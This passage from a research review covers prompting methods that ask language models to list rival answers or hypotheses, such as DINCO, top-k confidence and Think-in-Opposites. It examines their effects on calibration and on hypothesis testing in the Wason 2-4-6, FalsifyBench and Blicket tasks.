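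Two other results suggest that much of the shift was uniform. Tian and colleagues measured how accuracy rises as the least confident answers are discarded. On this measure, asking for four guesses did worse than asking for one in nine of the 15 combinations of model and question set, and better in five. (The measure also falls when the answers get worse, so it doesn't test discrimination alone.) They also applied temperature scaling, which rescales all of a model's confidences with one fitted number. After rescaling, four guesses had a better Brier score than one in only nine of the 15 combinations, and for GPT-4 on SciQ the score was worse, at 0.185 against 0.165. Someone with a batch of marked answers could therefore have got much of the benefit by rescaling the confidences from single guesses, without asking for rivals.

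Still, the benefit didn't come just from writing more. In one version of the experiment, GPT-3.5 answered first and rated its answer in a second message. With a single guess, its ECE on SciQ was 0.340. Writing out step-by-step reasoning before the answer lowered it only to 0.323, while giving four guesses lowered it to 0.130. Koriat and colleagues used a similar control for effort with people and got the same result.

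### "Could you be wrong?"

Hills (2025), in *Could you be wrong*, tried a simpler prompt, putting the question in the title to ChatGPT-4o after it had answered. Hills gave three demonstrations:

- ChatGPT had sorted words such as "home" and "salary" between the names Sara and John along stereotyped lines. After the follow-up it pointed out the stereotype.
- It had picked an answer to a medical question about a disease of the Glianorex, an organ that doesn't exist. After the follow-up it noted that the disease appeared to be fictional. The researchers who invented the organ had found that even the best model they tested recognised the limits of its knowledge only 3.7% of the time.
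- It had described the "too much choice" effect, in which more options supposedly make people less likely to choose, without mentioning that the effect often fails to replicate. After the follow-up it brought up the failed replications.

Hills ran each case more than ten times, got consistent results, and found similar behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The demonstrations are decent evidence that a model can produce relevant objections that its first answer left out.

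Hills's three examples don't measure calibration, because Hills collected no confidence ratings and chose questions on which the first answer had a known fault. ChatGPT correctly began its reply with "Yes" all three times. But if it also replies "Yes, I could be wrong" after naming the capital of France, the user can't tell from the reply which answers to doubt. Testing this would require a mix of right and wrong answers, with a confidence rating before and after the follow-up.

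### DINCO: rating each rival separately

Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, address a different weakness, which they call suggestibility. When a model knows little about a topic, merely showing it a claim can raise the confidence it reports in that claim. As a result, when the model rates incompatible claims one at a time, its ratings can add up to more than 100%. Their method, DINCO (Distractor-Normalized Coherence), uses the excess to correct the original rating.

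1. The model answers the question and generates rival answers. With access to the model's internal probabilities, the user can search for the most probable distinct answers. Otherwise the user asks for a list.
2. The model rates its own answer and each rival in separate prompts, so that it never sees two of them together.
3. A small second model, trained to judge whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, discounts rivals that duplicate each other or don't contradict the original answer.
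4. The user divides the original rating by the total of all the ratings after discounting.
5. The user averages the result with self-consistency, which is the share of repeated attempts at the question that give the same answer.

With $f(c_0)$ for the model's confidence in its own answer and $f(c)$ for its confidence in a rival $c$, steps 3 and 4 amount to

$$f_{\text{norm}}(c_0) = \frac{f(c_0)}{\beta}, \qquad \beta = \max\Bigl(1,\; f(c_0) + \sum_{c} f(c)\, w_{\text{unique}}(c)\, w_{\text{contra}}(c)\Bigr).$$

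Here $w_{\text{unique}}$ is about one half for each of two claims with the same meaning, one third for each of three, and so on. $w_{\text{contra}}$ runs from 0 for a rival compatible with the original answer to 1 for one that fully contradicts it. The final score is $\tfrac{1}{2} f_{\text{SC}} + \tfrac{1}{2} f_{\text{norm}}$, where $f_{\text{SC}}$ is the self-consistency.

Suppose a model says with 60% confidence that the South Korean actor Kang Ji-hwan was born in 1980. In a separate prompt, it also gives 60% to 1990. The total is 120%, so the corrected confidence in 1980 is 0.6/1.2, or 50%. If it also gives 60% to 2000, the total is 180% and the corrected confidence is 33%. If the third claim were instead "he was born in the year 1990", it would duplicate the second, so each of the two would get half weight and the corrected confidence would stay at 50%. The claim "he was born in the 1980s"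 would add nothing to the total because it doesn't contradict 1980.

In the example with three different years, suppose the model answers the question five more times and says 1980 twice. With the original answer, that makes three out of six, or 50%. The final score is the average of 33% and 50%, or about 42%.

The division can lower a rating but never raise it. If the rivals' ratings are low enough that the total stays under 100%, $\beta$ is 1 and the original rating doesn't change. The method also depends on finding the rivals, because the total leaves out any plausible birth year the model doesn't generate.

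Real cases can be more extreme. Qwen3-8B was asked what Carla keeps in her cello case in the film *The Living Daylights*, and it answered "A gun" with 100% confidence. It also gave 100% to a bomb, a stash of drugs and a jar of pickled gherkins, and 99% to a jar of pickles, though each jar counted only about half toward the total. The total came to 591%, which cut the confidence in "A gun" to 17%. The reference answer is "A machine gun", so the model was arguably right, and the correction made its confidence less accurate. GPT-4.1 was asked how many years a certain Tunisian mufti had served. It answered two with 100% confidence, then gave at least 80% to every other number from one to ten.

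DINCO can lower confidence in wrong answers more than in right ones, on average, because the total it divides by tends to be larger when the original answer is wrong. Wang and Stengel-Eskin found this difference in totals for Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA and for GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA, a set of harder factual questions. The table compares DINCO with other methods. DINCO and self-consistency each had a budget of about ten calls to the model, while the ten guesses came from a single call.

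| Method | Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA: ECE | AUROC | GPT-4.1, SimpleQA: ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rating of the answer | 0.240 | 0.817 | 0.547 | 0.644 |
| Ten guesses in one reply | 0.341 | 0.604 | 0.338 | 0.632 |
| Self-consistency | 0.236 | 0.785 | 0.220 | 0.750 |
| DINCO | 0.097 | 0.879 | 0.089 | 0.786 |
| DINCO with access to text only | – | – | 0.161 | 0.605 |

DINCO's ECE was lower than the best competing method's by an average of 0.077 on TriviaQA, 0.092 on SimpleQA and 0.055 on claims in short biographies. In these main experiments, DINCO used five rivals and five repeated answers. Wang and Stengel-Eskin also tested self-consistency with 100 samples on TriviaQA, which took 7.6 times as much computation as DINCO, but it barely improved on its result with ten samples and didn't close the gap. The ratings of the rivals can sometimes expose an answer that is consistently wrong,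 which repeated sampling can't do.

Without the discounts in step 3, the ECE of the divided rating for Qwen3-8B rose from 0.171 to 0.358, which is worse than not dividing at all. The averaging in step 5 does not always help. It improved AUROC for all four small models in the main TriviaQA comparison, but it raised ECE from 0.084 to 0.177 for the smallest, Qwen3-1.7B.

The last row of the table matters most for people who use commercial models through a chat window or a basic programming interface and see only text. For them, DINCO still improves ECE, but its AUROC of 0.605 is well below the 0.750 from self-consistency. DINCO's AUROC was also lower with Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 0.697 against 0.748. These users can better identify which answers to check by asking the question ten times and counting how often each answer comes up.

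In DINCO, the model rates each rival answer without seeing the others and doesn't reconsider its own answer. The correction is a simple division. The results show that a model's ratings of rival answers contain information about its errors, but not that the model will use this information if a prompt tells it to "consider alternatives" within one reply. An agent would get the benefit only if the software around it made the separate calls and did the division.

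### One reply that has to add up to 100%

Wang and Stengel-Eskin argue against having a model rate rival answers together, because it can simply adjust the numbers to add up, which hides the inconsistency that DINCO uses. However, *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (Wang, Ma and Liu, 2025) reports good results from rating answers together. Its prompt asks the model to list all possible answers in one reply and give them probabilities that sum to 1. For open questions, it adds a "None of the above" option to cover any answers the model hasn't listed. The table shows GPT-4.1's results on multiple-choice questions, mostly medical or professional, and on open questions.

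| Prompt | Multiple choice: ECE | AUROC | Open questions: ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer and its probability | 0.263 | 0.648 | 0.277 | 0.679 |
| Two guesses | 0.178 | 0.734 | 0.186 | 0.705 |
| All answers, summing to 1 | 0.136 | 0.760 | 0.100 | 0.718 |

GPT-4.1's accuracy hardly changed, so its gains came at least partly from rating its answers better. Its AUROC also rose, so the fall in its confidence was at least partly selective. For Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, the full distribution cut ECE on multiple choice from 0.425 to 0.202, but AUROC only rose from 0.658 to 0.670, so most of the gain came from lower confidence overall.

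Much of the improvement comes from requiring the confidences to sum to 1. When Wang and colleagues dropped this rule, GPT-4.1's ECE on multiple choice went back up to 0.223 and its AUROC fell to 0.680. They then tried dividing the confidences by their total afterwards instead, as DINCO does. This gave an ECE of 0.109 on multiple choice, even lower than with the rule, but on open questions AUROC dropped from 0.718 to 0.674.

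The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Wang and Stengel-Eskin compared DINCO with a prompt for ten guesses that didn't constrain their total confidence, so their evidence is against listing rivals without that constraint. In both papers, calibration improves most when support for a rival has to lower confidence in the original answer. With only the instruction "list some alternatives," the model can list them and still report 95% confidence in its original answer.

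### Confidence in one's own answers

A chat model receives the conversation as a transcript that marks each message as the user's or its own. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested whether this label affects the confidence of six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. For each option in a set of four-option exam questions, they put the same answer either in the model's own message or in the user's, then asked the model how likely that answer was to be correct.

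The models gave higher confidence to answers labelled as their own than to answers labelled as the user's. The difference averaged 18 percentage points when they stated a percentage and 27 points when they chose from a scale running from "very low" to "very high". On the percentage scale, it ranged from 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 35 for Qwen3 30B. GPT-5.2 also gave higher confidence to answers labelled as its own, by 11 points in percentages. Confidence across the four options should add up to 100%, but depending on how the researchers asked, the total averaged between 198% and 315% under the model's label and between 135% and 243% under the user's.

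The researchers inserted all four options themselves, so an answer was the model's "own" only in the sense that the transcript attributed it to the model. The percentage prompts asked about "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other, which may have added to the effect. Three of the four options are always wrong, so lowering confidence in every option will improve ECE and the Brier score. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues saw no clear difference between right and wrong answers in how confidence changed, though some of the largest gaps were on wrong options that the model rated close to 0% when they were attributed to the user and up to 60% when they were attributed to the model.

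Their remedy is to present the model's answer as part of a user's message before asking for a rating. If the effect carries over from rating to criticism, which they did not test, then "find the flaws in your answer" is a poor prompt, because the model is already overconfident in that answer. Presenting the answer as someone else's in a new conversation should produce a less favorable assessment. This won't remove the overconfidence entirely, because the ratings added up to well over 100% even when the answers were attributed to the user. A user who openly disputes an answer can also push a model into abandoning a right one.

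This bias doesn't explain DINCO's advantage. DINCO and the plain rating that Wang and Stengel-Eskin compared it with both use prompts that present every claim, including the original answer, as "a candidate answer" in the user's message.

### Medical images, where most prompts failed

Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, tested models that answer questions about medical images, such as which organ a scan shows or whether it looks abnormal. They used 2,012 questions and compared prompts on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Only the top-k variants, which ask the model for several candidate answers, consistently improved calibration.

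Top-k was the only prompt in the comparison that asked for alternatives, so the result is limited evidence against counter-hypothesis prompts. The others asked for step-by-step reasoning, asked for confidence in words instead of numbers, asked for it in a separate query, or warned the model that it would be punished for confident mistakes. The warning resembles the instruction to be fair and unbiased, which helped people less than considering the opposite did. The separate query called the model's answer a "proposed answer", which is close to what Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend, and it didn't reliably help either.

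The top-k prompt asked for three guesses with probabilities summing to 100%. The model had to write each guess followed by its probability, so it rated its first guess before writing any rival. Rereading the alternatives therefore can't have lowered its confidence in that guess. The requirement to leave some probability for two more guesses may be enough to lower it, in which case a prompt could improve the stated confidence without the model examining any particular rival.

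The gain was also small. On open questions, top-k lowered ECE from 0.419 to 0.356. Platt scaling, which fits a curve from stated confidence to observed accuracy on a set of answers marked right or wrong, lowered it to 0.042. Platt scaling takes almost no computation to apply, while a top-k reply took about 92 tokens (word fragments), compared with 26 to 40 for a plain answer with a rating. If a model's only problem is that its stated confidence is too high, and marked answers are available, Platt scaling is clearly the better fix.

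Platt scaling can't improve AUROC, though, because it keeps the answers in the same order of confidence. To change that order, Byun and colleagues added a second signal: they compared the model's answers for the original image and a slightly altered one to measure whether the answer depended on the image. This raised AUROC by an average of 5.3 percentage points over the uncorrected ratings. The improvement came from new information about the case, which asking a model to be careful doesn't provide.

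### Why the results differ

The experiments disagree partly because they measure confidence differently. They can measure the probability a model assigns to the words of an answer, the confidence it states or the confidence its behaviour suggests. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that these are not interchangeable, and that one can be well calibrated while another isn't.

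In *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*, Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) had seven models reason about multiple-choice questions, then added the words "So, the answer is" and measured the probability of the option the model chose. They looked for phrases in the reasoning that predicted this probability. Many of the phrases associated with higher confidence sound like doubt, including "maybe", "perhaps" and combinations of "option" with "wait" or "hmm". Phrases about checking for a mistake were associated with lower confidence. The doubtful phrases may go with higher confidence because a model that goes through the options and dismisses them has only one left at the end. Whatever the reason, hedging words in a model's reasoning are poor evidence that a counter-hypothesis prompt has made it less sure.

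It is less clear whether the phrases themselves cause the confidence. Ozaki and colleagues told the models to avoid the five phrases most strongly linked to high confidence, and ECE fell for six of the seven models. But ECE also fell for five of the seven when they told the models to use such phrases, and it should have risen if the phrases caused the confidence. For one model, Qwen2.5, avoiding the phrases also raised accuracy from 27% to 50%, which would reduce overconfidence even if the model's confidence ratings stayed the same. Perhaps any instruction about wording changes how these models reason.

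Listing rival answers works best when the model has several plausible candidates, as with a half-remembered fact. On olympiad mathematics, Wang and colleagues found that it reduced accuracy and worsened calibration. Qwen3-4B got 73.4% of the problems right when it gave one answer with a probability, 68.4% when it gave two guesses and 67.0% when it gave a full distribution. ECE rose from 0.239 with one answer to 0.281 and 0.305, respectively. They suggest that a derivation leads to one result, with each step either right or wrong, so the model has no natural second candidate and has to make one up. Training the model on the task largely reversed the harm, but a user who only writes prompts can't do that.

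Most of these experiments used models that are now at least a year old. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) tested a related technique on newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The model read a short scene and a hypothesis, estimated the probability that the hypothesis was true, and then estimated it again after learning one more fact. For example, wet ground and umbrellas suggest rain, but less so if there is a water-splashing festival nearby. In one condition, the model gave a single probability each time. In another, it gave five candidate probabilities with weights, and Jhang took the weighted average.

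Using five estimates reduced the share of answers at the extreme ends of the scale in all 15 set-ups, but it often weakened the response to the new fact. The models normally moved in the right direction by 16 to 29 points, and using five estimates changed that movement by −13.7 to +0.5 points, depending on the model. The scenes have no true probabilities, so nobody can say which answers were better calibrated. For an agent, however, a less extreme number isn't worth having if it then moves less when the logs contradict it. The lost movement seems to come largely from the averaging. For Gemma 31B, the loss was 2.9 points with the weighted average and 7.0 with a plain average, and it disappeared when Jhang used only the estimate the model had weighted most heavily.

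## Choosing tests that could refute the first explanation

Considering alternatives can change which evidence an agent collects, so it can help even if nobody asks the agent how confident it is. In Anthropic's incident, for example, a count of all errors would have exposed the monitoring agent's mistake however sure the agent was. Since 1960, psychologists have studied how people choose evidence, often with a number game in which the tests that come naturally to players can't reveal their mistake.

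### Wason's 2-4-6 task

The psychologist Peter Wason told 29 people that the triple 2-4-6 obeyed a hidden rule. They had to discover the rule by proposing their own triples, and the experimenter told them whether each one obeyed it.

Suppose a player guesses that the rule is "even numbers going up by two" and proposes 8-10-12, 20-22-24 and 100-102-104. Each gets a yes, so the player announces the guess as the rule. The actual rule is "any three numbers in increasing order". Every triple that fits the guess also fits this rule, so testing more of them would never have produced a no. Trying 1-2-3 would have exposed the mistake, because the player would have expected a no and got a yes.

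Only six of Wason's 29 players were right the first time they announced a rule, though 21 eventually found it (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, *Failing to Falsify*, 2026). Wason compared how often players proposed triples that broke their current guess (incompatible tests) and triples that fitted it (compatible tests). Players who were right the first time averaged 1.79 incompatible tests for every compatible one, while the others averaged 0.24. This is only a correlation. Being able to think of many possible rules might lead players both to do well and to try stranger triples.

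Experiments that change how people test are better evidence. *Training People to Think in Opposites Facilitates the Falsification Process* (Branchini, Burro and Bianchi, 2023) found that a short training session in "thinking in opposites" helped more people find the rule, and find it sooner. More of the trained people treated the direction of the numbers as important, and they tried descending triples earlier. *Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason's rule-discovery task* (Branchini, Bianchi and Burro, 2025) compared a group that analysed the properties of the starting triple with a group that also named the opposite of each property. Thinking in opposites nearly doubled the success rate, and not because people tested more triples. The group that only analysed properties helps control for effort, much like the group in Koriat's experiment that wrote supporting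 reasons.

### When a confirming test can refute

In 1987, Klayman and Ha objected that a test people expect to succeed can also prove their guess wrong, depending on how the guess and the true rule overlap. In *FALSIFYBENCH*, Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026) work through the possible cases, and the table shows the main ones with number rules.

| The guess is | Guess | True rule | Triple that fits the guess | Triple that breaks the guess |
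|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too narrow | Even numbers going up by two | Increasing numbers | Can't refute it | Can: 1-2-3 gets a yes |
| Too broad | Increasing numbers | Even numbers going up by two | Can: 1-2-3 gets a no | Can't refute it |
| Partly right | Three even numbers | Increasing numbers | Can: 6-4-2 gets a no | Can: 1-2-3 gets a yes |

A triple refutes a guess only if it fits either the guess or the rule but not both. A player who tries a triple that doesn't fit the guess may therefore learn nothing. For example, a player in the first row who tries 3-2-1 gets the no they expected, because the triple fits neither the guess nor the rule.

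On this account, trying what one expects to work isn't a bias in itself. It fails in Wason's game because he paired a very broad rule with a starting triple that suggests a narrow one. But a player who doesn't know the rule can't tell which row of the table applies, and so needs to test both triples they expect to fit and triples they expect not to. Similarly, an agent that suspects that large files crash a program should try both another large file and a small one.

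### What the two prompts ask for

Jhaveri and colleagues adapted Wason's game to test language models. Their test set has 16 rules in four groups of four, and each starting triple fits all four rules in its group. For example, 97-67-37 fits "all prime", "non-increasing", "all positive" and "contains a prime". Each group has five starting triples, and each triple is used once with each of the four rules as the hidden rule, for a total of 80 episodes.

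An episode lasts up to 45 turns. In each turn, the model guesses the rule and then proposes a triple. It gets feedback on whether the triple fits the rule, but never on whether the guess is right. An episode counts as solved if the right rule appears among the guesses at any point. This scoring is generous because a model gets credit even if it later abandons the right rule, and it favors models that change their guesses often.

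The models played with a plain prompt based on Wason's instructions and with two prompts based on experiments with people:

- **Think-in-Opposites** tells the model to pick one feature of the example, imagine a triple that is opposite in that feature, and test it. If the new triple still fits the rule, the feature is probably irrelevant. The prompt also says outright to "test triples that both confirm and contradict your current idea".
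- **Dual-Goal** doesn't mention opposites or contradiction. It calls triples that fit the rule DAX and triples that don't MED, and asks the model to discover both rules. Logically this adds nothing, because the MED rule is just "not DAX". It may still help by making a triple that fails look like an example of something the model is looking for.

Neither prompt asks for a rival explanation. Suppose the hidden rule is "all even", the starting triple is (12, −36, −36), and the model guesses that the second and third numbers must be equal. If it tests an opposite triple, in which they differ, such as (3, 4, 5), the answer is no because 3 and 5 are odd, and the model wrongly concludes that equality might be crucial. A model that had thought of "all even" would look for a triple on which the two rules disagree, such as (2, 4, 6), and the answer yes would refute its first guess. Testing opposites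 is easy because it doesn't require a rival explanation, but such a test distinguishes the first guess from the true rule only by chance.

### Where the 42% to 56% comes from

Jhaveri and colleagues report that rule discovery rose from 42% to 56% on average in a study of eleven models. They count three Qwen3 models twice, with and without thinking mode, in which a model writes out long reasoning before it answers, so the study covers eight models in eleven set-ups. The 42% and 56% match the averages for the six set-ups with thinking mode. The table gives separate averages for set-ups with and without thinking mode, calculated from the results for each model.

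| Prompt | Solved, with thinking (6 set-ups) | Incompatible tests per compatible test | Solved, without thinking (5 set-ups) | Incompatible tests per compatible test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 42% | 0.30 | 19% | 0.44 |
| Think-in-Opposites | 55% | 0.46 | 25% | 0.50 |
| Dual-Goal | 57% | 0.65 | 13% | 0.46 |

Across all eleven set-ups, the success rate was 32% with the plain prompt and averaged 39% with the other two prompts. With thinking mode, both of these prompts clearly increased success and the share of incompatible tests. Without thinking mode, neither prompt changed the tests significantly, and Dual-Goal lowered success.

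In many of the successes without thinking mode, the model guessed correctly before running any tests. Not counting those, the five set-ups solved 29 of 400 episodes with the plain prompt, 58 with Think-in-Opposites and 18 with Dual-Goal. Think-in-Opposites therefore doubled the number solved, but that number was very small to begin with. Qwen3-32B with Dual-Goal solved 10% of its episodes, all on the first guess, and its tests led to no further successes.

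A likely reason is that these models had no room to do what the prompt told them. The instructions limited answers to one or two lines, and without thinking mode the models wrote an average of 6 to 24 tokens per turn, barely enough for the triple. With thinking mode, they wrote a thousand or more. A developer who adds a counter-hypothesis prompt but requires the reply to contain only a command may see as little benefit.

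### Did the refuting tests cause the gain?

Set-ups with a higher share of incompatible tests solved more episodes, both with and without thinking mode. But turning on thinking mode raised success for all three Qwen3 models even though they made fewer incompatible tests.

| Model, plain prompt | Solved: without → with thinking | Incompatible per compatible: without → with thinking |
|---|---|---|
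| Qwen3-8B | 6% → 21% | 0.35 → 0.15 |
| Qwen3-14B | 23% → 34% | 0.72 → 0.19 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33% → 41% | 0.50 → 0.14 |

Jhaveri and colleagues conclude that thinking mode helps, but not by reducing confirmation bias. The models may have drawn better conclusions from the same kind of evidence, or thought of better rules.

Their check on the models' prior beliefs also supports this. They gave three Qwen3 models a list of 12 rules that fitted the starting triple, told them that each was equally likely, and allowed only five guesses and four tests. Think-in-Opposites roughly doubled the ratio of incompatible to compatible tests for the two larger models, from 0.87 to 1.91 and from 1.00 to 2.05, but success stayed at 79% for one and rose from 77% to 79% for the other. For the smallest model, success rose from 69% to 78%. This version of the task is much easier, because five different guesses from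 a list of 12 would include the right rule 42% of the time without any testing. Still, once a model has a list of rival rules, prompting it to run more incompatible tests seems to add little.

The gains were also uneven across rules. Averaged over the six set-ups with thinking mode, Dual-Goal raised success on rules about sign, such as "all negative", from 14% to 72%. On rules about number properties, such as "all prime", it lowered success from 65% to 57%, while Think-in-Opposites raised it to 71%. (These category results don't add up exactly to the overall success rates, so only the large differences should count as evidence.) Klayman and Ha's argument suggests one explanation. If the rule is "all prime", a guess of "all positive" is too broad, and the model needs to propose positive triples that aren't all prime. Those triples fit its guess, so they count as compatible. The ratio therefore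 treats the most useful test in that situation as a sign of confirmation bias.

More reasoning could also explain part of the improvement, since both prompts usually led models to write more. It can't explain all of it, because Qwen3-14B went from 34% to 58% with Dual-Goal while writing only 1% more per turn, and QwQ-32B went from 50% to 59% with Think-in-Opposites while writing 17% less. The study didn't test a prompt that tells models to analyse the triple carefully without mentioning opposites, though Branchini and colleagues included one in their study of people.

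### Newer models in a game of categories

Bertolazzi and colleagues criticise the number game because it doesn't track how each guess relates to the true rule. In their game, FalsifyBench, the hidden rule is a broad category such as "animal", and the three starting items come from a narrower one, such as "vertebrate". The natural first guess is therefore too narrow, and only items outside it can refute it. Twelve models each played 100 games of up to 20 turns. A separate call to the same model judged whether the proposed items fitted the rule. Some of these judgements were wrong, but the errors had little effect on which models succeeded.

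GPT-5.2-Chat solved 75% of the games and GPT-OSS-120B 68%, while the best model without extended reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.1, solved 41%. Models that mostly tried to confirm their guesses did worse. Confirming tests made up 66% to 82% of all tests for the models without extended reasoning but only 27% for GPT-5.2-Chat, which made about 2.7 refuting attempts for every confirming one. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model in Jhaveri's study, made 0.66 with the plain prompt. The games differ too much for an exact comparison, but some newer reasoning models evidently try to refute their guesses without being told to, so prompting them to do so helps less. Size matters too, as the small reasoning model GPT-5-Nano solved only 12% of its games.

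To check whether these attempts were useful, Bertolazzi and colleagues had GPT-5-Mini label how each guess related to the rule. For almost every model, the guess was too narrow in more than half of the test turns, so trying to refute it was usually the right choice. Models that made more of these attempts refuted more of their wrong guesses. GPT-OSS-20B had the highest rate, with 59% of its tests refuting the current guess, but GPT-5.2-Chat solved more games with a rate of 50%.

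One of GPT-5.2-Chat's lost games suggests what else a model needs. The hidden rule was "artifact", and the starting items were a relay, a primary coil and a solenoid. The model began well:

1. It guessed that the items needed electromagnetic coils, tried a capacitor, a resistor and a diode, and got a yes.
2. It widened its guess to electrical or electronic components, tried a gear, a spring and a pulley, and got another yes.
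3. It tried happiness, freedom and velocity, got a no, and announced "tangible physical objects", which was wrong.

By then its guess had become too broad. The model needed to propose "man-made things", and it came close with "man-made components of engineered systems". But it also tested whether the words had two syllables, contained the letter "o" or ended in a consonant, and it ran out of turns. It had run plenty of tests that could refute its guess, but it never proposed the right alternative.

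Such guesses about spelling or sound appeared in 92% of the games GPT-5.2-Chat lost and 98% of those GLM-5 lost. These figures overstate the link somewhat, because a lost game runs the full 20 turns and gives a model more chances to make at least one odd guess, while GPT-5.2-Chat's wins took under six turns on average. Repeated failure could also lead a model to make odd guesses, so they may be a result of losing rather than its cause.

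### Eliminating several explanations at once

The Blicket task is closer to finding a fault in a system, because the player has to work out what makes a machine turn on. Some of the objects in a room are "blickets". The machine turns on either when any blicket is on it (an OR rule) or only when all of them are (an AND rule). The player chooses which objects to place on the machine, sees whether it turns on, and finally says which objects are blickets.

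GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, found that language models reliably worked out OR rules but struggled with AND rules, even when the evidence for both was equally good. Adults show the same bias, and young children show it less. The bias persisted across several prompting methods. One method, similar to a generic counter-hypothesis prompt, required the model to reflect on its plan and "self-evaluate any potential issues" before every action.

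One of their puzzles, adapted from experiments with people, shows the difficulty. Objects A and B each do nothing alone, but A and C together turn the machine on. C may be enough by itself, or the machine may need both A and C. Placing C alone would decide between these explanations. Someone who believes that C is enough would expect the machine to turn on, so Wason's measure would class the test as confirming. The only reason to run it is the rival explanation, which predicts that the machine will stay off.

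GX-Chen and colleagues built an agent around this idea:

1. The model proposes explanations, and the software discards duplicates until it has a set of distinct ones.
2. The software treats all of them as equally likely, whatever the model would have preferred.
3. The model chooses actions to eliminate as many of them as possible.
4. The agent updates the set after each observation and repeats the process.

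Step 2 works against the bias towards OR rules. If the model weighted the explanations by its own beliefs, a test that separates AND from OR would hardly seem worth running. With equal weights, the value of a test depends only on how it divides the set. If $k$ of $t$ explanations predict that the machine will light up, the expected number that the test eliminates is

$$\frac{k}{t}(t-k) + \frac{t-k}{t}\,k = \frac{2k(t-k)}{t},$$

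which is largest when half of them predict each outcome. With eight explanations, an even split eliminates four, while a test that singles out one explanation eliminates 1.75 on average. A test aimed only at the focal hypothesis is often of the second kind.

With eight objects in the room, the agent explored better and answered more questions correctly when it started with more distinct explanations, and it did as well on AND rules as on OR rules. The instruction to eliminate explanations stayed the same while their number varied, so this result is better evidence than the number game that the alternatives themselves help, beyond the advice to test critically. But the method has the same weakness as DINCO, since it can't test an explanation that the model never proposes. The task also has a small, well-defined set of possible rules, and GX-Chen and colleagues leave open whether the method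 works for more complicated causes.

The task has become much easier for the best models. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) notes that GPT-3 and PaLM could not work out the machine's causal structure from observations alone. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) gave six later models a version with four objects, two of which worked the machine, and let them choose their own tests. GPT-5 found both the objects and the rule in 22 of 24 AND trials and all 24 OR trials. Adults who chose their own tests did so in 34 of 51 AND trials and 48 of 51 OR trials. Weaker models still showed the older preference for OR. DeepSeek's reasoning model, for example, solved all 24 OR trials but only eight AND trials. Samiei and colleagues write that even strong models trail the top humans on AND rules, but they define top humans as people with perfect scores,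 so no model could have beaten them.

Another of their experiments is relevant to prompts that make an agent imagine tests without running them. A group of 102 people proposed tests but saw the results of someone else's. With AND rules, only 12% identified the right objects, compared with 45% of people who just watched and 69% of people who ran their own tests. They may have done worse than people who only watched because the mismatched results confused them, but proposing tests was still no substitute for seeing the results of those tests.

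### Training the habit into a model

Jhaveri and colleagues also tried Think-in-Opposites on the Blicket task, using 192 episodes with four or eight objects and a third type of rule, in which exactly one blicket must be on the machine. The results resembled those of the number game. With thinking mode on, Think-in-Opposites raised average success from 52% to 62%, and more than half of that gain came from Qwen3-32B. With thinking mode off, it made no overall difference.

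The researchers then tried to train a model to look for refuting tests without the prompt. A teacher model played 1,600 number games with the Think-in-Opposites prompt, which produced 72,000 test turns. The researchers replaced that prompt with the plain one in the records and trained a student model to reproduce the teacher's reasoning and choice of triple. They left out the turns in which the teacher guessed the rule, so that the student would learn how to test. They then evaluated the student on rules that were not in the training games.

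| Model, with thinking mode | Number game: solved | Incompatible per compatible | Blicket task: solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, plain prompt | 21% | 0.15 | 32% |
| Qwen3-8B, Think-in-Opposites prompt | 36% | 0.35 | 40% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on its own opposites games | 35% | 0.31 | 34% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on the 32B model's plain games | 44% | 0.22 | 36% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on the 32B model's opposites games | 59% | 0.38 | 38% |
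| Qwen3-32B, plain prompt | 41% | 0.14 | 57% |
| Qwen3-32B, Think-in-Opposites prompt | 61% | 0.54 | 86% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on its own opposites games | 64% | 0.33 | 77% |

In the number game, a model trained on its own opposites games did about as well as the same model with the prompt. The gain was clear for Qwen3-32B but just short of significance for Qwen3-8B. The biggest improvement was from 21% to 59%, but training Qwen3-8B on the larger model's plain games, played without any instruction to think in opposites, brought it to 44% with no significant change in the share of incompatible tests. More than half of the improvement could therefore come from imitating a stronger player.

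On the Blicket task, the number-game training clearly helped only Qwen3-32B, which went from 57% to 77%. This is still below the 86% it reached with a prompt written for the task. The Qwen3-8B versions gained between two and six points, which could be chance.

The researchers also tested the models on hard competition mathematics, which is further removed from the training. They told the models whenever an answer was wrong and let them retry up to five times. On AIME 2025, Qwen3-8B eventually solved 33% of the problems before the training and 60% after it. On BeyondAIME, a harder set, it went from 30% to 40%. Both gains were narrowly statistically significant. Qwen3-32B gained seven points on AIME 2025 and two on BeyondAIME, but neither gain was significant. The training seems to have made the smaller model more likely to abandon a failed line of reasoning. But training on 1,600 long games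 might do that whatever the games teach, and the researchers didn't give the mathematics problems to a model trained on plain games.

In the retries, the model also always knew that its answer was wrong, so it never faced the hardest part of an agent's problem, which is deciding whether to doubt an answer that may be right. By contrast, the monitoring agent received no message that it was wrong for about an hour. Each test in the number game is also quick and harmless and gets a clear yes or no, whereas an agent's tests can take time, change the system or return ambiguous results. Jhaveri and colleagues say they don't yet know whether the benefit carries over to areas such as planning, tool use and debugging.

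## Medical diagnosis with a list of rival explanations

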